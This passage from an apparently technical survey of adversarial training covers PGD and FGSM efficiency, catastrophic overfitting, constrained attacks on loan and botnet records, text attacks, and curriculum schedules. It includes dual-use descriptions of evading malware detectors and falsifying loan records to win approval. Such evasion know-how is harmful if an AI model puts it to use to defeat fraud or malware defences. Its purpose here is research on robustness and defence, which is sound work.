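| 10 | 47.1% | 2,027 minutes |

Going from one step to three added 19 points, while going from five to ten added 3.5 points and took nearly 15 more hours. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) offers a likely reason, which is that the network's internal activations change quickly in the first few steps of an attack and very little afterwards, especially in adversarially trained networks. Hou and colleagues therefore recompute a layer only when its input has changed enough, and report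 comparable results from adversarial training with 30% of the usual computation.

A random start gives the attack a different route to a high loss each time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the resulting variety is not what makes the training work. When they pushed every PGD example to a corner of the ℓ∞ region, so that each pixel changed by exactly 8/255, robust accuracy barely changed (50.6%, compared with 50.5%).

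Restarts run the attack from several random points and keep the altered input with the highest loss. They help when one run gets stuck, but they multiply the computation, so they are mainly useful in testing. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested with 50 steps and ten restarts, or 500 gradient computations per image. That would be too slow for every training batch, and Mądry and colleagues saw final losses cluster tightly, which suggests that training would gain little from restarts.

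### Starting from a stored perturbation

Stored adversarial examples become less useful as the model changes, but their perturbations can still be good starting points for the next attack. Zheng and colleagues showed that examples made against the network from one epoch (one pass through the training data) remain nearly as effective against the network from the next. Their method, ATTA, saves each image's perturbation and resumes the attack from it in the following epoch, so one step per epoch adds up to a strong attack. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, ATTA reached the same loss as a 12-step attack started from scratch.

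Training usually crops and flips each image at random, so a saved perturbation no longer lines up with the image. ATTA records the transformation and reverses it before saving the perturbation. Without this step, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. The network changes quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them every ten epochs.

The linear example shows why discarding helps. Retraining changed the second weight from −1 to 0.5. Starting from the stored change (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), PGD with steps of 0.04 needs three steps to flip the retrained model's label, because it must first undo the change to the second feature. Starting from the clean input also takes three steps, so using the stored change saves no steps.

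With one step per batch, ATTA reached 51.0% robust accuracy in 134 minutes, compared with 47.1% in 2,027 minutes for ten-step PGD. Reuse cannot explain the whole fifteenfold saving, because ordinary one-step training, which makes the same number of attack steps per batch, took 435 minutes. Much of the difference probably comes from ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs. ATTA itself took 690 minutes with ten steps, so the fairer estimate is that cutting the steps from ten to one made training about five times faster and lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points.

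*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images. The method stores the last perturbation for each synthetic image and reuses it without computing a gradient if the loss at that point has not fallen. Otherwise it computes one gradient, tries two or three step sizes along it, and keeps the best. It ran 1.4 times as fast as multi-step PGD. Li and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable or slightly better, but their own figures are slightly lower, by about 0.2 points, on all four datasets.

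### Sudden collapse in one-step training

A network trained on one-step examples can do well for many epochs and then lose all robustness to multi-step attacks within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

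The collapse is easy to miss because most of the training log improves. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined a similar network, saved every 100 batches, and found that clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one. A three-step PGD test also failed to reveal the collapse, with measured robust accuracy as high as 86%. Detecting it therefore requires running a stronger attack, such as ten-step PGD, on held-out images after every epoch.

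In Pan's definition, which anyone can apply to such a log, accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

Earlier signs of the collapse can be detected with closer monitoring. An attack step should raise the loss, but *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that it lowers the loss on a few training examples before the collapse. Pan found that the one-step and multi-step attack directions also diverge over the 200 to 300 batches beforehand. That is less than one epoch, so checks at the end of each epoch would not reliably detect the change in time.

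The collapse occurs because FGSM assumes that the loss changes linearly near the input. Its single step finds the worst input only if the gradient is roughly constant across the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well gradients at nearby points agree and found that this agreement fell sharply at the collapse. The full step then lands on inputs that are no longer difficult, and the network in effect trains on clean data.

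#### What prevents it

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. Their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255 also show how much the step size matters:

| Starting point | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Clean image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 38.9% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.0% |

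Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of a random start to more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it helps by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps the perturbation where the linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. A random start with a step of 10/255 produces perturbations of about the same ℓ2 length as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. When they trained with plain FGSM at that smaller step, robust accuracy was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

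In their experiments, the random start worked up to a limit of 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255. It can also fail when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) saw plain FGSM training collapse at epoch 20 and the random-start version at epoch 74. Two-step PGD had not collapsed after 110 epochs.

Jia and colleagues reasoned that the first of the two steps supplies a better starting point, and that a stored perturbation could do the same for free. Their method, FGSM-PGI, starts from perturbations saved in earlier batches or epochs and penalizes differences between the network's outputs at the old and new perturbations. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared it with twenty other methods, using the same network and training schedule for each. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation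 Ratio* later added a method to the same benchmark that changes only the norm used for the FGSM step. These are CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over random seeds:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 1,902 s |
| FGSM with a different step norm | 46.8% ± 0.1 | 1.02 × plain FGSM |
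| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 5,612 s |
| FGSM-PGI (stored perturbations) | 49.9% ± 0.1 | 2,647 s |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalizes disagreement between gradients at nearby points, but computing the penalty takes up most of the time that one-step training saves. FGSM-PGI comes within a point of multi-step training in under 40% of the time. Its drawback is memory use, because each saved perturbation is as large as its image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for multi-step training.

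Pan proposes detecting the collapse and reversing it instead of preventing it. Training keeps a running average of the network's weights, and when accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best, the trainer replaces the current weights with the average. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the reset, while half did without it. The method is sensitive to timing, because with a threshold of 10 points, one of the same runs reset an epoch later and ended at 7.9% robust accuracy instead of 50.6%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average changes along with the weights, and in one run of the method without the reset, the validation score stayed high while test robustness vanished. Taking two or more steps per batch is simpler and safer if there is enough compute.

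### Training for several norms

Increasing robustness under one norm can reduce it under another. Suppose that retraining the linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks produces weights (2, 0, 0) and bias −0.76. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) now scores 0.24, and only its first feature affects the score, so the smallest limit that lets an attack flip the label is 0.12 in every norm.

| Norm | Before retraining | After retraining |
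|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.086 | 0.12 |
| ℓ2 | 0.131 | 0.12 |
| ℓ1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The retrained classifier withstands the ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 that fooled the original, but an ℓ1 attack of size 0.13 that used to fail now succeeds. Removing the two smaller weights raised the ℓ∞ limit but not the ℓ1 limit, which depends only on the score and the largest weight. The ℓ1 limit fell because the score dropped from 0.3 to 0.24 while the largest weight stayed at 2. Because an ℓ∞ attack exploits the sum of the absolute weights, training against it favours relying on few features. Training against an ℓ1 attack, which exploits only the largest weight, favours spreading the reliance over many.

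A trainer who needs robustness under more than one norm can attack each input under every norm and train either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss. Wong and colleagues cite two 2019 papers, one by Tramèr and Boneh and one by Maini and others, that extend adversarial training to several types of attack. Each added norm increases attack time, and the perturbation limits must be chosen carefully, because if one norm's limit is too large, the others can contribute almost nothing to training. A team that trains for a single norm should still test under the others, since retraining can weaken the model there without any sign in the training log.

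## Generating examples under semantic and domain constraints

The size of a change under a norm can be a poor guide to whether an input's meaning has changed. Moving a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The change is as large as possible under every norm, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a photograph slightly can also produce a large norm distance, though people hardly notice the difference. A small norm is therefore not necessary for preserving meaning, and the handwritten 7 that became a 1 showed that it is not sufficient either. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same two points about whether images look alike.

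A semantic constraint directly specifies the changes allowed to an input. Using one requires a search method that finds failures among those changes and a check that each result is valid and keeps its label.

### Transforming an image

Rotation, shifting, brightness and colour each depend on only a few numbers, so an attack can search over those numbers instead of thousands of pixels. It looks for the setting φ, within a permitted range, that maximizes the loss L(θ, T(x, φ), y), where T applies the transformation. Angles from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps, combined with whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction horizontally and vertically, give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of an image. Trying them all is feasible in a test but too slow for every training batch. During training, the trainer can instead draw ten settings at random and keep the one with the highest loss.

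The team does most of the checking when it chooses the range for each transformation. These ranges may have to differ by class. For example, turning an image upside down doesn't change the correct label for a cat, but it turns a 6 into a 9. Similarly, a car can change hue and keep its label, but a hue change can turn a red traffic light green. Rotation also leaves empty corners, and if only the altered images have them, the network may learn to recognize the corners.

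When no short list of transformations covers a failure, a learned distance can replace the norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the activations two images produce in a neural network, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. An attack may make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance below a limit. However, *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of images that LPIPS rates as close but people see as different, and an attack that searches for high loss could also produce such pairs.

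### Searching a generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) or an autoencoder produces an image G(z) from a list of numbers z, called its latent code. Nearby codes often give images that differ in recognizable ways, such as pose or lighting, so an attack can start from the code of a known failure and search for a small change η that maximizes L(θ, G(z + η), y). If the failure is a real photograph, the team must first find a code that reproduces it, and should confirm that the reproduction still causes the error. If the generator cannot draw traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle, for example, the search would start from a different scene.

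Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many small steps, so an attack can alter the image at many points. After each step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) shifts the partly cleaned image along a gradient that makes the classifier more likely to predict a chosen wrong label. The remaining steps can then blend the change into a natural-looking picture.

Checking that the label still holds is harder. *ScoreAdv* notes that Dhariwal and Nichol had already used a classifier's gradient in much the same way to make a diffusion model generate a chosen class. If the adversarial shift is too strong, the image may therefore show the target class, so that the classifier's prediction is correct despite contradicting the stored label. Staying close to the original code does not rule this out, so people still need to look at a sample of the images.

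Diffusion models can also help retraining without generating adversarial examples. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds ordinary synthetic images to adversarial training and aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. The combination improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These results support using more data and better representations, but they are not evidence of whether adversarial images made by diffusion are good training examples.

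### Searching a simulated scene

The car-detector experiments treated every missed car as a failure. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, searched instead for errors that would cause a whole braking system to fail. The system had to stay at least two metres from any obstacle, and it relied on an image classifier to detect them.

To narrow the search, they first analysed the system twice without the real classifier, once assuming that every classification was right and once that every one was wrong. If a scene is safe under the first assumption but unsafe under the second, a classifier error there could matter. They then sampled only such scenes, varying the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the image, and simulated the whole system for each error they found. One misclassified car was too far away to be a hazard, but another,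 driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, was close enough to break the two-metre rule. As with the car detector's images, nobody has to label the scenes by hand.

In a second experiment, a network had to detect a cow on the road so that the car would brake. The network reached 95% accuracy, but the search found positions, orientations and colours of the cow that led to a collision. Dreossi and colleagues added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network, which scored about 92% on validation images. The car still hit the cow, but at a lower speed because it began braking earlier.

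This is weak evidence against retraining, because the set of misclassified images was probably tiny. The accuracies reported on it for different versions of a modified loss that ignores low-confidence errors (0%, 11%, 67%, 77% and 89%) all fit a set of nine images. The modified loss appears to raise accuracy on those images from 11% to 89%, but the best version got only 50% of the original test images right. Its log loss on the test images was 0.70, about what a network would score by giving "cow" and "not cow" equal probability every time.

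### Structured data

Rows in a database have no visual similarity to preserve, but they have to describe something that could exist. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) therefore defines a constrained attack as the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error while the input still satisfies every constraint. Constraints on records take several forms:

- An immutable field is one that the attacker cannot change, such as a credit bureau's record of past defaults.
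- A range or type limits a single field. An amount must be positive, and a count must be a whole number.
- A relation ties fields together, as when one field is the ratio of two others.

Suppose a loan application lists an income of 40,000, a debt of 12,000 and a debt ratio of 0.300. A lender's model rejects the application when

10 × ratio − 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.9

is above zero. The score is 3.0 − 2.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model rejects it. An attack that lowers only the ratio, to 0.28, brings the score to −0.1 and wins approval. But no applicant with that income and debt has a ratio of 0.28, so the record is invalid. If the attack instead raises income to 44,000, the ratio must fall to 12,000 / 44,000 = 0.273. The score is then 2.73 − 2.2 − 0.9 = −0.37, and this approval comes from a consistent record.

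#### Penalties and repairs

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turn written constraints into attacks automatically. A mask keeps immutable fields fixed. Each other constraint becomes a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies it and grows with the violation:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
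| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| Both of two constraints | Sum of their penalties |
| Either of two constraints | Smaller of their penalties |

For the invalid application, the penalty is |0.28 − 0.300| = 0.02. The first attack, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximizes, so each step balances increasing the loss against reducing the violation. Where a constraint's penalty does not suit a gradient method, C-PGD repairs the record after each step by overwriting the field that violates the constraint.

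Whether the attack succeeds can depend on when it repairs the example. If it restores the ratio from 0.28 to 0.300 only at the end, the score returns to 0.1 and the attack fails. Repairing after every step lets the attack go on to raise income, which changes the score in a way that survives the repair. Computing the ratio from income and debt inside the attack also helps, because the gradient for income then includes its effect through the ratio.

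Their second attack, MoEvA2, uses no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps those that do best on three goals, which are a wrong answer from the model, a small change and a low total penalty. It therefore also works on random forests, which have no useful gradient. Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on neural networks for loan applications and for botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers). These are the shares of records for which each attack found a valid adversarial example:

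| Attack | Loans | Botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver to restore validity | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 9.85% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 97.48% | 100% |

The solver either found no valid record close enough or found one that the model classified correctly. C-PGD failed on botnet traffic because the 360 relations between fields produced conflicting gradients.

Retraining on valid examples from MoEvA2, the stronger search, helped more. On loans, retraining on C-PGD examples reduced MoEvA2's success rate only from 97.5% to 94.9%, while the same number of MoEvA2 examples reduced it to 85.2%. On botnet traffic, MoEvA2 examples reduced the success rate from 100% to 0.8%. The attacks in these tests had four times the perturbation limit used to make the training examples, which makes the botnet result more impressive and may explain part of the weak result on loans.

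#### Filtering afterwards and constraining the search

Running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid results can miss most of the valid adversarial examples. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on loan data using CAPGD, a constrained version of PGD. Filtering left an average of 3.7 valid examples that changed the model's answer. Recomputing the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term after every step produced 2,071, and also freezing the fields that a borrower cannot alter produced 2,832.

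Freezing fields produced more valid attacks because the altered records no longer broke other constraints. The published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 answers with or without the mask, but about a quarter of those records broke another constraint without it, and none did with it. On a set of online card payments, by contrast, freezing fields cut the valid attacks from 94 to 4, because the model relied mostly on information that a fraudster could not change. Training on changes to such fields would waste effort on attacks that nobody can carry out.

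Categorical fields need a repair too. Software usually stores a field such as card type as a row of zeros with a single one, and a gradient step can leave a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. The repair sets the largest entry to one and the rest to zero. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, a testing tool that makes the same repair and gives less weight to implausible examples when it scores a model. As defined in the paper, however, the penalty for an invalid category applies only to records beyond a distance threshold, so an invalid record close to the original still counts in full.

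*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) applies diffusion to structured data, refining adversarial loan records step by step to reduce the sum of squared violations of six relations. It reports that the refined records fool the network as often as those from PGD, C-PGD and CAPGD and come much closer to satisfying the relations. The remaining violations may still matter if a lender's software rejects any record with an inconsistent instalment.

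There is less evidence on defences. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that adversarial training is the most common defence for tabular models, but that researchers have done little to test attacks against defended models. Zeng and colleagues did test a defended model, and on loan data adversarial training raised the area under the precision–recall curve, a score suited to rare classes, from 0.105 to 0.316 under the constrained attack. That is higher than the undefended network's 0.308 on unaltered records, which is unusual for a defended network under attack. Training and testing also used the same type of attack, so the result needs confirming with a different one.

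### Editing text and software

Text attacks usually work by substitution. TextFooler ranks the words in a sentence by their influence on the model's answer and replaces the most influential with words of similar meaning, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The new sentence should keep the original's meaning and grammar, but software can only estimate whether it does. DeepWordBug changes characters instead and produces "pKorly executed comedy".

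For programs, the attack has to edit the file itself, because many combinations of feature values don't correspond to any working program. AIMED, an attack on malware detectors, makes about ten edits to a Windows malware file, runs the result in an isolated virtual machine to confirm it still works, and uses a genetic algorithm to evolve the versions that come closest to evading detection. Each example takes about 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD on the detector's input features.

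### Whether unrealistic examples are good enough

Unrealistic examples take much less compute to generate, so a team would prefer to train on them if they protected against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this protection in three domains. In each, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with the realistic method.

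For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on examples from DeepWordBug or TextFooler. For botnet traffic, they trained a neural network against PGD or against FENCE, which changes related traffic features together so that the record stays valid. For malware, they retrained a random forest on examples from AIMED, from PGD or from MoEvA2. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack, with PGD as the unrealistic method for malware:

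| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
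| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, were therefore as good as realistic ones for botnets, partly useful for text and almost useless for malware. Training on DeepWordBug examples for 20 epochs instead of five still never matched training on TextFooler examples, and increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference.

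All the MoEvA2 malware examples satisfied the listed constraints on relations between features, but retraining on them left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below the original model's. The constraints ruled out some impossible files but did not direct the search towards the changes that AIMED makes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the realistic and unrealistic examples resemble each other. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes made by the two kinds of attack, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443.

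Similarity of direction cannot fully explain the results, because text scored 0.89 and 0.92, within the botnet range, but gained much less. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the DeepWordBug examples were clustered in the model's internal representation, while TextFooler's were more spread out. The three domains also differed in model and training method, and the PGD malware examples came from a separate neural network because a random forest has no gradients to follow. With so few domains, their explanation is a reasonable guess. A team can run the comparison itself on a few hundred realistic examples before deciding whether to train only on examples that take less compute to generate.

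### Checking that the label still holds

TextFooler counted as realistic in those experiments, but readers may still notice changes that meet an automatic standard of realism. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, without saying which were which. Each person labelled the texts as positive or negative and judged whether a computer had altered them.

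| Texts | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

Readers noticed most of the attacks. For retraining, it matters more whether the altered texts keep their original labels, and this varied widely by method. TextFooler's texts kept their labels almost as well as unaltered ones, while for BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether the label held. The study covered only English reviews of up to 50 words, so the rates may differ for other kinds of text.

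A grammar checker missed many of the errors that people noticed. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who compared the texts with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

#### How wrong labels arise and what they do

A search for model failures tends to collect examples with wrong labels. Suppose an attack tries 1,000 rewrites, of which 50 change the correct answer, and the model is right 90% of the time on every kind of rewrite. It correctly gives a new answer to 45 of the 50 and makes a mistake on 95 of the other 950. The attack counts all 140 as successes because the model's answer differs from the original label. Nearly a third of these counted successes are correct answers, although only 5% of the rewrites changed the correct answer.

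Retraining then teaches the model to get those cases wrong. If readers were as reliable on the altered reviews as on the originals, their 71.9% agreement would mean that about 22% of the labels were now wrong. If the errors are random, the model minimizes its loss by giving the original label a probability of 0.78, so it becomes underconfident. Systematic errors do more harm. If an attack often replaces "good" with "bad" and keeps the label "positive", retraining teaches the model to ignore the words that carry the sentiment.

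This damage doesn't show up on a test set from the same attack, because that set contains the same errors. If 22% of the labels are wrong, a model that classified every text correctly would score 78%, and one that had learned the errors could score higher. So the test labels need checking as much as the training labels.

For text and images, a team can ask people to label a random sample of altered inputs from each attack, mixed with unaltered ones and with the original labels hidden. People's agreement with the original labels on the unaltered inputs is the baseline, since they disagreed with 11% of the original review labels too. With 200 altered inputs per attack, the estimated error rate is accurate to within about six percentage points. If agreement on the altered inputs falls well below the baseline, the team should tighten the constraint or drop the attack, because removing only the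 bad examples found in the sample would leave others in the rest of the training set.

People cannot always determine the correct label from the input alone. Running an altered malware file shows whether it is still harmful, but nobody can tell from a loan record whether the borrower will repay. For an altered loan record, the correct label depends on what the change represents. If an applicant who earns 40,000 only claims to earn 44,000, the risk of default is the same and the original label is still correct. If the applicant really earns 44,000, the risk may be lower, and the model may be right to approve the loan.

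## Ordering examples by attack strength

Once a team has valid adversarial examples, it has to decide how hard the examples should be at each stage of training. It can keep the perturbation limit fixed and vary only the attack strength over training. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in the rule they use to decide when to stop the attack.

### Adding steps when progress stalls

In standard adversarial training, the network faces a strong attack from the first update. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, argue that it then overfits to that attack. Their method starts with unaltered images and adds PGD steps as training goes on:

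1. Set the number of steps, k, to zero and train on unaltered images.
2. After each epoch, measure the share of validation images that the network gets right under every PGD attack of k steps or fewer.
3. When that share has not risen for ten epochs, restore the best weights so far, raise k by one and continue.
4. Finish when accuracy stalls at the largest k, which is 7 for CIFAR-10.

Each attack starts from the clean image and uses a step size of ε/k, so its steps can add up to exactly ε. With k = 1 the attack is FGSM.

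Cai and colleagues found that the network lost robustness to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under six-step PGD fell from almost 100% after the seven-step stage to below 10% after the nine-step stage. To prevent this, they used batch mixing, which fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from every strength used so far. In the last stage on CIFAR-10, a batch of 200 contains 25 unaltered images and 25 examples from each of the seven attacks.

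They also add quantization, which rounds each pixel value to 4 bits, or 16 levels, before the network processes a test image. To measure the effect of each part, they counted a test image as correct only if the network withstood a whole set of attacks. These included PGD with up to 100 steps, examples made on other networks, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong attack that optimizes the change directly. The results for a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 were:

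| Training | Without quantization | With quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Batch mixing | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without quantization, the curriculum did four points worse than standard training, and adding batch mixing removed almost all the robustness. Yet the network trained with both the curriculum and batch mixing classified 73.4% of images correctly when the attacks had at most seven steps. It had learned to withstand the attacks it trained on but almost no stronger ones. Cai and colleagues call this a failure of attack generalization and use quantization to correct it.

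The whole gain over standard training therefore depends on quantization. Quantization raised the standard network's accuracy by 0.9 points and raised the accuracy of the network trained with curriculum and mixing by 63 points. The full method reached 88.5% clean accuracy, compared with 94.3% for standard training.

#### Why quantization can mislead a gradient attack

A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. An attack that ignores the rounding has a gradient to follow, but it can waste steps on changes that the rounding removes.

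Suppose the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.7 rounds each feature to the nearest tenth. The first PGD step of 0.04 moves the input from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.46, 0.24, 0.36), which rounds back to the original, so the score stays at 0.3. The second step moves it to (0.42, 0.28, 0.32), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and scores −0.05, an error. Rounding therefore hides the weakness from an attack that takes only one such step, but does not remove it.

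Cai and colleagues explain the gain differently. In their account, rounding leaves fewer distinct inputs within the limit, so a strong attack often ends at the same input as a weak one, which the network has already learned. Both explanations fit the table. An attack designed for rounding could help distinguish between them. For example, it could measure the loss on the rounded image but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. Cai and colleagues do not describe how their attacks handled rounding, although they note that earlier work had easily broken defenses that used quantization alone.

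Later evidence favours the less flattering explanation. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) left the method out of their comparison in *SAT* partly because they found that it suffers from gradient obfuscation, meaning that its gradients mislead the attack.

Wang and colleagues had already tested the curriculum on a WideResNet, a larger network, and found almost no advantage. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.06%, compared with 45.8% for standard training, but accuracy was lower under the Carlini–Wagner attack (42.28% versus 46.8%) and on clean examples (77.43% versus 87.3%). They describe the method only as a gradual increase in PGD steps, so it is unclear whether they also used quantization or batch mixing. If they did, the test failed to reproduce the large gain; if not, it agrees with the left-hand column of the table, where the curriculum alone gives no gain.

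### Stopping at a convergence threshold

Wang and colleagues also object to using the number of steps as a measure of difficulty. Extra steps can overshoot, and the same number of steps can leave the attack nearly complete on one image and far from complete on another. They instead use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) to measure how much further each attack could go.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the attack's current point, xᵏ, and let x⁰ be the clean input. FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient predicts within the perturbation limit:

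$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching features and adds the results. To solve the maximization, write x − xᵏ as (x − x⁰) − (xᵏ − x⁰). Only the first part depends on x. Its inner product with g is largest when every feature moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. The result needs no search:

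$$c(x^k) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

The first term is the largest increase in loss that any permitted change could produce, estimated from the current gradient, and the second is the increase from the present change, estimated the same way. FOSC is never negative. It is zero when every feature with a nonzero gradient has moved as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss, or when the gradient is zero.

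For the linear classifier, take the loss to be the negative of the score, so that the gradient is (−2, 1, −0.5) everywhere. With a limit of 0.1 and steps of 0.05, FOSC starts at 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 and falls as follows:

| Stage | Input | Score | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| After step 1 | (0.45, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| After step 2 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | −0.05 | 0 |

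#### The falling threshold

Dynamic adversarial training, the method that Wang and colleagues built on this measure, sets a threshold for FOSC and lowers it in a straight line during training. PGD stops on each image as soon as its FOSC falls below the threshold, or after a maximum number of steps. At epoch t the threshold is

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, the threshold started at c_max = 0.5 and reached zero at T′ = 100, out of 120 epochs. In the linear example, the threshold at epoch 60 is 0.2, so the attack stops after one step, with a FOSC of 0.175, without flipping the label. At epoch 70 the threshold is 0.15, so the attack takes a second step, which flips the label.

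Implementations should follow the paper's explanation rather than its pseudocode, which reverses the threshold comparison. As printed, the pseudocode would keep altering images that had already met the threshold and stop altering the others.

The threshold also has to suit the loss. With the logistic loss, the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, and FOSC in the example starts at 0.149 instead of 0.35. The attack would not need its second step until about epoch 84. Wang and colleagues suggest setting c_max to the average FOSC on a batch of weak examples, such as FGSM examples, which puts c_max on the right scale.

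The schedule still handles inputs poorly when the network classifies them with high confidence. If the clean score were 5, the logistic gradient would be so small that FOSC would start at about 0.002. The schedule would allow only one step on that input until epoch 100, then abruptly require a complete attack. In a deep network, the loss can be nearly flat at the clean image but rise steeply elsewhere within the limit, so a low FOSC may mean that the attack has barely begun.

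#### The evidence for weak attacks early on

To check that FOSC measures attack strength, Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained eight-layer network with ten-step PGD and sorted the resulting examples into 20 groups by FOSC. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on the groups with lower FOSC. As PGD took more steps, FOSC fell towards zero on every image they followed, while the final losses differed widely from image to image. This makes it easier to set a single threshold for all images with FOSC than with the loss.

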